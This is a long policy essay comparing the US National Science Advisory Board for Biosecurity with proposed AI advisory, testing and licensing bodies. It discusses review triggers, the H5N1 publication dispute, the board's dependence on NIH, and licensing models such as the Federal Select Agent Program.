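# Lessons from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for AI advisory and oversight bodies

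## The biosecurity board and the AI bodies compared with it

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, here "the board") is a committee of outside experts that has advised the US government since 2005 on biological research that someone could misuse. It cannot stop an experiment, withhold a grant or block a publication, so any influence it has comes through the officials who receive its reports. Governments setting up bodies to test, advise on or license artificial intelligence face several of the problems the board has faced, and its record gives them evidence of how one design for such a body has worked.

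### Dual-use research and the founding of the board

Dual-use research has a legitimate scientific purpose but could also be used for a hostile one. In October 2005 the journal *Science* published a paper by researchers who had rebuilt an influenza virus with all the identified gene sequences of the 1918 strain, which had killed tens of millions of people. The work could help explain why that strain was so lethal and how to counter a similar one, but a hostile laboratory could also learn from it. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea 2007), a history written for the US Congress, recounts that the Secretary of Health and Human Services consulted the board before publication. The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They recommended that an editorial on the security implications accompany the article, and *Science* printed one in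 the same issue.

The board grew out of worries that sharpened in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, then convened a committee on biotechnology and terrorism under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee met between April 2002 and January 2003, and its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, made seven recommendations. As Shea summarises them, scientists and publishers would themselves govern the publication of sensitive results, and the existing system of local review for recombinant DNA work would expand to cover "experiments of concern". A new national board inside the Department of Health and Human Services would provide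 advice and leadership for the whole arrangement.

The department chartered the board in March 2004. *New US board for biosecurity*, Miller's news report on the launch, described the approach as voluntary and based on guidelines rather than laws that punish noncompliance. Tommy Thompson, then Health Secretary, promised better security for dual-use research but added that "we must protect our open process of scientific discovery". The board first met on 30 June 2005, almost sixteen months after the announcement.

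The voluntary model was still open to question in 2007. Shea observed that year that Congress could legislate an oversight mechanism if no effective one existed, and left open whether the government's existing tools could adequately control the risks.

### What the charter provides

The board is a federal advisory committee, a group of outside experts that advises US agencies under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law sets rules on charters, membership and open meetings. The National Institutes of Health filed the board's most recent charter on 7 April 2024 and publishes it on its page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. The Health Secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and picks the chair. Members serve in their individual capacities for overlapping terms of up to four years, and may stay on after their terms expire until they are replaced. The board also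 has non-voting officials from at least eight departments and offices, including Defense, Agriculture, Energy, State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, provides the board's staff. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and prepares the agenda. The agency therefore runs the board's secretariat while also funding much of the research whose risks the board advises on.

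The board gives "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations", and nothing in the charter obliges an agency to follow them. Two of the twelve responsibilities that Shea lists from the first charter, in 2004, concern individual projects: giving guidance on specific experiments that represented a new or especially complex kind of dual-use research, and responding to institutions that wanted further advice after a local biosafety committee had rejected a proposal. The 2024 charter concentrates on policies and frameworks. It also covers training and capacity questions for maximum-containment laboratories, when the Secretary asks about them, and any other biosafety or biosecurity issue the Secretary assigns. A Secretary could still use that last provision to send the board a single paper or experiment, but case review is no longer a listed duty.

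A Secretary of Health and Human Services chose to create the first board, but the law now requires one. A 2006 law gave the board some duties concerning high-containment laboratories, but only on request, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2016) still described its task as giving advice "as requested". The department kept the board in existence by renewing its charter for two years at a time; the National Institutes of Health's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) announced one renewal, effective 7 April 2018. In December 2022, Congress wrote the board into statute. Under the U.S. Code section *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, the Secretary "shall establish" the board, and its duties on the oversight of dual-use biomedical research no longer depend on a request.

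That section sets no minimum number of voting members and no schedule of meetings. A Secretary who lost interest in the board could not lawfully abolish it without Congress, but could leave most of its seats empty. The same could happen to an AI committee if its statute requires it to exist but does not require the government to use it. This lesson is an inference from the text of the law, not a conclusion Congress has drawn.

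### The policies that the board advised on, or that followed

The policy history consists of six federal measures. Several concern gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The dispute is over changes that make pathogens more dangerous.

- **2012:** The first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, required federal agencies to review the work they funded.
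- **2014:** A second DURC policy placed review duties on the universities and other institutions that carried out the research.
- **2017:** The framework known as P3CO set up federal review of proposed funding for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
- **2024:** A single policy combined the DURC and P3CO strands, with a start date of 6 May 2025.
- **May 2025:** Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy.
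- **July 2026:** The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies, banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and assigned possible cases to a new review body.

The board's influence is clearest in the middle of this sequence. From October 2014 it served as the official advisory body for the government's reassessment of gain-of-function research, which led to P3CO. In March 2023 it delivered a report proposing a new oversight framework. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, that report informed the 2024 policy.

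The executive order came one day before that policy was due to take effect, when institutions had already drawn up plans and procedures to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its implementation notice, and that by 9 May no other agency had issued guidance on carrying out the order. In September 2026, more than a year later, NIH's page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* said that potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects remained on hold until the agency set its own requirements under the July policy.

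The July policy does not mention the board. Funding agencies had 90 days to create the new review body. Its members are to be officials and subject experts, and it makes a recommendation on each proposal it reviews. The board has never had that routine role in funding decisions.

### The board in 2026

In September 2026 the National Institutes of Health still displayed the April 2024 charter on the board's page. That charter was due to expire on 7 April 2026, two years after filing, unless the department renewed it. The statutory duty to have a board continues even if the charter expires.

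The same page listed five voting members out of a possible 25. Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University, a former White House science official, is the chair. The others are Shannon Benjamin, who works on environmental health and safety at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks; Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech and Emory University; Syra Madad, who directs the special pathogens programme of New York City's public hospitals; and Dennis Metzger, an emeritus immunologist at Albany Medical College. The page also listed eleven non-voting officials, including Jeffery Taubenberger, acting head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, who led the 2005 *Nature* paper that published the last three gene sequences of the 1918 flu virus.

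The board's current assignment on that page is to propose ways to identify and reduce the risks of computational biology, including biological AI models, which developers train mainly on biological data such as gene or protein sequences. The members are to consider how to evaluate models for their ability to help with dangerous biological tasks, how to control access to them, and how to use draft guidance on model misuse from the US AI Safety Institute. This is demanding work for five people, and the 21 fields from which the charter suggests the Secretary might draw expertise, ranging from plant health to export controls, do not include computer science or AI, though the list is not exclusive.

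The assignment also refers throughout to the goals and categories of the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced. Under the July 2026 policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to follow developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that the government chose to monitor this work rather than ban funding for it. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The subjects of the board and the interagency group therefore overlap, and the policy does not define how the two should relate.

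### Four kinds of AI body

"AI oversight body" covers institutions with very different powers, and the board resembles some of them much more than others.

AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They work largely on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task. They produce their own evidence, whereas the biosecurity board has mostly judged evidence that others produced.

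The closest match to the board is an advisory committee, in which experts also offer advice and officials decide what to do with it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the Commerce Department to establish one, the National AI Advisory Committee. A more recent example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has a broader scientific remit. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named its first members in March of that year.

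Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the state's permission before it builds or releases certain systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced general-purpose models in the United States in 2023. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a partial step towards licensing, since they require providers of public services that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The biological counterpart is the Federal Select Agent Program, which legally requires laboratories to register before they hold listed pathogens and toxins. The board has no part in granting those registrations.

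Under an outside audit requirement, a company must arrange for an independent party to do the checking. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Hiring bias is very different from pandemic risk, but people propose the same mechanism for advanced models. US biosecurity policy recently added a similar check. The July 2026 review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

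Each of these bodies needs a review trigger, a test for whether a project or model must undergo review. The DURC policies could start from a list of pathogens. AI has no obvious equivalent, so proposals often use a capability of concern, meaning something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm.

### Why writers on AI look to biosecurity

The comparison is attractive partly because biosecurity and AI oversight have begun to merge. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, DNA synthesis screening and laboratory regulation in a single chapter on prevention. But the comparison also extends to AI risks unrelated to pathogens, where it rests on similarities in the problem of oversight.

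Government has few experts in either biosecurity or AI. The people who best understand a new laboratory technique tend to be those who use it, which is why the board's founders wanted outside scientists and why the first charter excluded federal employees from voting. The problem is harder in AI because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and an oversight body would have to judge those same companies.

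The risks are also hard to estimate. When the board considered the 1918 flu paper, it had no record of past misuse from which to calculate a probability, so its unanimous verdict was a judgement. The 2026 policy still depends on this kind of judgement, because research counts as having the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Evaluators can measure how well an AI model performs on a test, but it is much harder to estimate how much that performance would add to a real attack.

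In both biology and AI, the same knowledge can help and harm. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter, reported by Nextgov, asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories expected AI to bring great benefits for medicine, but saw a real possibility that it would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. The board faced a version of this dilemma with the flu genome. A regulator has much less control over a published method or a model that anyone can download than over a vial it can lock up.

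Most published comparisons cover US biosecurity oversight as a whole: grant conditions, laboratory registration, local committees and federal review panels. The board is one advisory part of that system, so successes and failures elsewhere in the system are not necessarily the board's. The system has also relied heavily on research funding to enforce its rules. The July 2026 policy reaches scientists mainly through federal funding, and its drafters acknowledged that stopping dangerous gain-of-function work by every US entity would require further legislation. The leading AI companies build their models largely with private capital, so conditions on research grants would give a government little influence over them.

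## Choosing what the body must review

A review trigger has to pick out the few projects worth an oversight body's time. US biosecurity policy began with a list of dangerous agents and experiments, and later gave more weight to what the research was likely to produce. AI proposals borrow from both approaches. AI laws have also added triggers with no close counterpart in biology, such as the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model.

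### The list of agents and experiments

The 2012 DURC policy and its 2014 companion applied the same two-part test. The research had to use at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, botulinum toxin, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and the two forms of the smallpox virus. It also had to produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated" to produce at least one of seven effects. In the text that the United States Government (2014) issued for research institutions, the seven are:

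- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or vaccination without a medical or agricultural reason;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent that is on the list.

A project that met both parts of the test went to a committee of at least five people at the institution, which decided whether it met the general definition of DURC. If it did, the work was supposed to wait until the funding agency had approved a plan to reduce the risk. Hard judgements were therefore needed only for the small group of projects that the list had already picked out, and any laboratory could check its work against the list's 15 names in minutes.

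### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox no longer seems to exist in nature, and the team wanted it as a possible smallpox vaccine. Critics worried more about smallpox, a close relative that officially survives in only two laboratories, because the work suggested that someone could recreate such a virus without a sample.

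The DURC policies did not cover the project because their list of agents included both forms of the smallpox virus but not horsepox. The last of the seven effects counted only for agents on the list, although it sounds like a description of recreating an extinct virus. The policies also applied only to US institutions that received federal money for life sciences research, and to foreign institutions whose work on a listed agent was supported by federal money. This team worked in Canada with funding from Tonix. Even if the list had named horsepox, the 2014 policy would have applied only if the university had US federal money for such work, or if Tonix, a US company, received federal life sciences funds.

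The US government had warned institutions in 2014 that research outside the list might also be DURC, and left them free to review more than the policy required. Federal oversight did not cover those extra reviews.

### What the board proposed and what the government adopted

The board proposed the seven types of experiment, but not the restriction to 15 agents. Its 2007 categories, reproduced in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023), refer to any "biological agent or toxin". The last category covered creating a novel pathogen or reconstructing any extinct one. The government dropped novel pathogens and limited extinct ones to those on its list. The board's wording would probably have covered the horsepox work, although the limits on federal reach would have remained.

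A working group of the board had drafted an oversight system in April 2007, before the board settled its own position. That draft, NSABB's *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Life Sciences Research* (2007), recommended that the scope of federal policy be "as wide as possible". It suggested covering privately funded work at institutions that also took federal money, which the 2014 policy later did for the 15 listed agents. It also asked the government to consider oversight beyond the traditional life sciences, because fields such as mathematical modelling might yield dangerous biological information. The 2014 policy included modelling in its definition of the life sciences, but it applied only to projects that used a listed agent, so it did not cover work done entirely on a computer.

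The working group combined its broader scope with more trust in researchers. In the NSABB draft, it acknowledged that virtually all life sciences research could be called dual-use, and it expected institutions to rely on the researcher's own judgement in most cases. Under the 2014 policy, the researcher made a first assessment, but the institution's committee made the decision. The government therefore covered less research but checked it more closely. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) credits the board with the idea that only a small set of experiments should raise serious concern, so both designs aimed to be selective.

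The board returned to the question of scope in its March 2023 report. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, summarise its main requests as a single federal policy and federal review of a wider range of research. Many virologists objected that the wider scope would cover too much work whose benefits far outweighed its risks, including vaccine development. Some also argued that the board had lacked enough expertise in virology. The board did not ask the government to include computer models in the scope of review, and recommended only that officials keep assessing their risks and benefits.

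*Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), the Institute for Progress think tank's reply to a White House request for comments, supported the board's recommendations but proposed covering computer models as well. It agreed with the board on ending blanket exemptions for certain kinds of research, but would exempt work on countermeasures to a pathogen circulating during a declared emergency.

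### The test of likely outcomes

The 2024 policy relied more heavily on the words "reasonably anticipated". Under the earlier policies, reviewers asked what results could be reasonably anticipated only if the research involved an agent on the list. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the two categories that the 2024 policy used. Category 1 contained nine outcomes similar to the older seven effects. Category 2, which had priority, covered experiments that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researchers started with.

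The policy was less strict about computer models. It recommended that institutions review models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, but this review was voluntary (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, 2026). The July 2026 policy likewise relies on experts' expectations.

It is unclear whether the 2024 wording would have covered the horsepox synthesis. Category 2 included the reconstruction of certain pandemic pathogens, but horsepox itself was unlikely to cause a pandemic. The work was dangerous because of what it revealed about making a different virus. A test based on outcomes lets reviewers consider that danger but does not ensure that they will.

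### Weighing a list against a judgement

Lists are useful because two reviewers will usually read them the same way. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists draw clear lines and make policies easy to follow, but argue that they adapt poorly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. Biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another to give it new traits, so an organism's name is a less reliable guide to its danger. They think lists still work well for controlling access to whole organisms, which is how the Federal Select Agent Program uses them.

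A rule based on outcomes can cover an agent that nobody thought to list, but reviewers may apply it differently. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) object that the US government has sometimes asked non-experts to apply vague standards, such as "reasonably anticipated". They want rules that treat similar cases the same way and leave little to local opinion.

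Interviews with virologists suggest a similar problem. Walsh and Gronvall analysed 20 interviews from mid-2024 and found that many interviewees objected to the term "novel pathogen" because it had no clear definition. Most said they would need laboratory results before they believed that an AI model could design one. An institution that followed the 2024 policy would often have had to judge a model without such results. The sample was small and few interviewees knew the AI policy debate well, but an institution would consult specialists like them.

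One remedy is to add numerical thresholds to the judgement. The Institute for Progress pointed to the federal definition of virulent Newcastle disease virus, a poultry pathogen, which includes any strain that scores 0.7 or more on a standard test in chicks. It suggested similar thresholds for common respiratory pathogens, and a team of forecasters at the National Institutes of Health to estimate the chance that an experiment would cross them. This would make decisions more consistent, but officials would have to set a figure for each pathogen and revise it as the science changed, which would bring back some of the upkeep of a list.

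The horsepox case suggests using a list as a minimum. Anything on the list would go to review automatically, and a named official or committee would have a duty to call in other work that seemed likely to cause comparable harm. This arrangement would work only if the reviewers had authority over the people doing the research.

### From dangerous agents to dangerous capabilities

Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted all seven of the board's categories to large language models. For example, they replaced a change in a pathogen's host range with a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model, and a more susceptible host population with a society that depends on AI-generated text and code. They concluded that research on large language models, and on generative AI generally, could count as dual use research of concern (DURC).

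This conclusion is too broad to serve as a review trigger. The board devised its categories to separate a few worrying experiments from the rest of biology, and a reviewer cannot use a test that selects a whole field to decide which project to examine first. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that general-purpose models have no single purpose against which to weigh their benefits, and that biologists already struggled with guidance that asked them to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible". They also note that conditions on government grants do little to constrain private AI developers. They think much of the DURC label's value is political, because it recognises how much the technology matters to society. Their practical recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse and independent "red-teaming", in which people try to make a model behave harmfully. A government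 could require both without calling the research DURC.

Pannu and colleagues proposed a narrower translation for biological AI models. They matched each outcome in the 2024 policy to a capability of concern. An experiment that helps a virus evade immunity, for example, corresponds to a model that can design a virus with that property. Before a model's release, they would test first for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. In 2025, they considered only one capability on their list, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated. They were therefore mostly listing capabilities they anticipated, whereas the 15 agents were already known to be dangerous.

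The data used to train a model is a more concrete test. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access controls at each level. Level 0 contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that links viruses to particular traits, such as the species they infect or how easily they spread among people. Level 4 covers virus variants that have enhanced traits and come from families that could cause a human pandemic.

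Some evidence supports this scheme's assumption about how data affects capability. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it improved on such tasks. But the scheme also assumes that data on what viruses do is more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if large models could learn enough from sequences alone. Their definitions still use "reasonably anticipated", a phrase they criticise elsewhere and want experts to replace with technical rules that name virus families, data types and quantities.

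Hanke and colleagues combine the two ideas in a proposal for review before training. A biological model would need a risk-benefit review if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they planned to train it on data from Levels 1 to 4. The data condition requires less judgement, but the capability condition can catch a dangerous project that uses unfamiliar data. The review would be voluntary at first and, if it proved workable, would become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

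AI law has mostly used triggers that are easier to measure. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can estimate these figures before training begins. But it can tell little from them about what the model will do, and the thresholds can go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

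### Two models put through the triggers

Suppose a university laboratory plans to help vaccine designers by building a small model that predicts which mutations would let coronaviruses escape human antibodies. It will train the model on measurements of existing variants. Suppose also that a large company plans to train a general-purpose model on a broad collection of text and code, using more than 10²⁶ operations. The results below come from applying the published tests to these invented cases.

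| Trigger | University's coronavirus model | Company's general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 DURC list | Not caught: coronaviruses are not listed, and the project handles no virus | Not caught: the project handles no listed agent |
| Capability of concern | Caught: predicting immune escape is its purpose | Unclear before training |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Caught: the data falls in Level 3 or 4 | Depends on whether the training data includes viral sequences |
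| Computing power | Almost certainly not caught | Caught |
| Developer's revenue | Not caught | Caught if revenue exceeds the threshold |

The thresholds in current law would not cover the university model, even though its developers could describe the worrying capability in their grant application. The EU law probably wouldn't cover it anyway, because it excludes models used only for scientific research. Reviewers might conclude that the benefit to vaccines justifies continuing the project and recommend that only approved researchers have access to the model.

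Read literally, the data test would require a review of the company's model if its training data included a public database of viral genomes, even if those genomes added almost nothing to the model's abilities. Hanke and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to biological models. A regulator who wanted to extend the proposal to other models would need a minimum quantity of data, or some evidence that the data affected the model's abilities.

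### When nobody knows what a model will be able to do

The main objection to a capability trigger is that no one knows a general-purpose model's abilities before it is trained. Hanke and colleagues largely agree. They argue for early review because many biological models have a specific purpose from the start, and they cite EVEScape, which was built to predict viral mutations that evade immunity. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can become able to help with biological weapons without anyone intending it.

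One reply is to measure the capability after training and make release depend on the result. Pannu and colleagues recommend this for biological models, with thresholds and responses fixed in advance, and it suits general-purpose models at least as well. But testing after training comes too late for some protections, such as removing dangerous data from the training set, and by the time the tests are complete the developer has spent its money and wants to publish.

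Developers also usually have earlier models to judge from. If a company's last model came close to a threshold, the company can reasonably expect a larger successor to cross it. Forecasters could estimate the probability of that, much as the Institute for Progress suggested for experiments on pathogens. This argument extends the biosecurity proposals, and it is weakest when a new training method produces a sudden jump in ability.

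Computing power can help at this stage because a regulator can use it without having to predict what a model will be capable of. The regulator could use it to decide which developers must run tests, and then use the test results to decide what further review or safeguards a model needs. Small biological models would still need a separate trigger based on their purpose or data.

A tool's purpose, even when clear, is an imperfect guide to whether it needs review. Walsh and Gronvall observe that many more AI tools come from outside pathogen research, and that someone might use a program for improving useful proteins on the proteins of a virus. Laboratory research can also produce unanticipated results, as the 2014 DURC policy acknowledged. The policy required scientists working with listed agents to notify their committee as soon as one of the seven effects appeared. An AI law could similarly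 require developers to report a capability of concern that they discover during training or use, though the report might come too late if anyone can already download the model.

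## Choosing its powers and whom it answers to

Once a review trigger brings a case before the reviewers, the outcome depends on whether anyone must follow their advice and on who controls their staff, agenda and membership. The board's best-known case, a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu papers, shows how much an adviser without legal powers can achieve and how much it depends on the agency that runs it.

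### The bird flu papers

By the autumn of 2011, two research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. NIH had funded the research, and the US government asked the board whether the journals should publish it.

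In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Members called this a first, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board and sent the authors and editors its "non-binding recommendations".

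In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the research, where the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers. The department reconvened the board in closed session on 29 and 30 March to judge the new versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points.

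The majority concluded that neither paper would immediately help someone planning an attack, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data might help health officials recognise worrying strains in animals, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted that the data would soon help surveillance, since existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

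The vote was advisory. In a press statement, NSABB (2012) explained that its advice would go to the NIH director and the Health Secretary, and that the department would consult the rest of the government before deciding. The government, in turn, could only advise the journals. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, said the journal would publish as soon as possible, subject to any outstanding legal issues.

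The Dutch government claimed a legal power over publication by insisting that Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He at first said that he would submit it without one, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. A Dutch minister then granted the licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). A lower court upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

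*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Authors and editors had still held back the two finished papers for months on the board's advice, which they were free to ignore.

### The complaint about the second meeting

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, sent NIH a six-page letter of complaint. He wrote that NIH's choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) covered the letter after it leaked. Osterholm directed CIDRAP, the Minnesota centre, and published its news service.

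He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar work themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He said the board heard from nobody involved in frontline H5N1 surveillance who could assess the claim that publication would help. He added that the classified security briefing did not cover the danger that careless or rogue scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. He also revealed that Fouchier had already found another mutation, not described in the paper, so the board might soon face the same question again.

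Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, rejected the charge in a letter that CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarised. She pointed out the board had considered revised papers, not the same ones twice. She wrote that her staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She also wrote that a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented the surveillance experts, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough.

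There is also a good defence of the reversal itself, because an advisory board that cannot change its advice when it learns more is of little use. The December advice had called for a secure way to share the missing details with people with a legitimate need for them. Participants in later discussions concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. Without it, withholding the details would have kept them from health officials in the countries most at risk of an outbreak. Members also had new information about the viruses.

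The exchange between Osterholm and Patterson shows how much of the process NIH controlled. NIH staff planned the meeting, and a senior NIH official answered the complaint about it. The letters cannot settle whether the meeting was biased, because both correspondents were parties to the dispute.

### Dependence on NIH

Patterson's office administered the board, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Official Discusses Reaction To Bird Flu Studies* (2012). If the members had condemned the flu experiments, they would have been criticising the funding decisions of their host, NIH. Six of them dissented openly, so NIH did not dictate their votes, but it did influence them by deciding which experts they heard.

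The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes some dependence unavoidable, since it puts a federal official in charge of every committee's meetings and most committees' agendas. But that official need not work for an agency that funds the research under review. The Health Secretary could move the board's staff to an office that awards no research grants, and members could choose some of the outside experts themselves. An AI committee would need similar protection if its host department also promoted the AI industry or bought its products. These proposals are inferences from the H5N1 dispute, though Osterholm did ask for more disinterested experts.

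Control over membership matters too. In July 2014 NIH ended the service of eleven members, nearly half the board, saying it wanted new people with fresh perspectives. The board lost much of its experience at once, three months before it began reassessing gain-of-function research. Turnover is normal on a committee with limited terms, and NIH's stated reason may have been its only reason. Still, members who can lose their seats so easily may hesitate to criticise the agency.

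Fixed terms give advisers only limited protection. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the National Science Board, whose members help govern the National Science Foundation and serve six-year terms set by law. A legislature that wants independent advisers would also have to restrict the grounds for removing them, in a way that would survive a court challenge.

### From advice to a licence

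A government that wants more than advice can require funders to consult reviewers before they pay. Under the July 2026 policy, researchers whose work could produce a dangerous result must prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to prevent that result. The new federal review body then has a 90-day target for making what the U.S. government calls a "final recommendation", but the funding agency makes the decision. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

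The funding agencies also set up the review body, which could recreate the board's dependence on NIH. The policy provides some safeguards by requiring the body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly on its recommendations every year.

Vague criteria do more harm when an oversight body has stronger powers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the broadly defined category of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

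The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would go further by barring agencies from funding high-risk life sciences research without the approval of a new, independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would make the final decision on whether a project counted as high-risk. Its nine members would be five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert, all from outside government, plus an executive director confirmed by the Senate. The President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain each removal to Congress. Members would receive security clearances so they could examine classified evidence.

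The bill has not become law. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. In June 2026, the *Risky Research Review Act* page on the bill tracker Congress Docket still listed the bill's last action as September 2025.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories directly, regardless of who funds them. Registration involves FBI background checks and an inspection, and laboratories must renew it every three years. Inspectors often arrive unannounced. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that by 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten organisations' permission to use listed agents. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous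 experiments.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risky behaviour. Their evidence is indirect, because the figures show that officials use their powers but not how many accidents or thefts this has prevented. All three interviewees in the study had worked as inspectors for the programme.

The study draws several lessons for AI:

- A licence can cover research and development as well as release, while sparing low-risk work.
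- Government inspectors can oversee a technical field if they get regular training and outside advice, although governments have struggled to hire AI specialists.
- Regulators should combine checklists for known hazards with case-by-case risk assessment, because the programme's list does not cover pathogens that someone might engineer.
- If nobody can yet assess the risks reliably, a government may need to slow or pause development.

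Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that some of these lessons rest on general arguments about regulation, not on the programme's own record.

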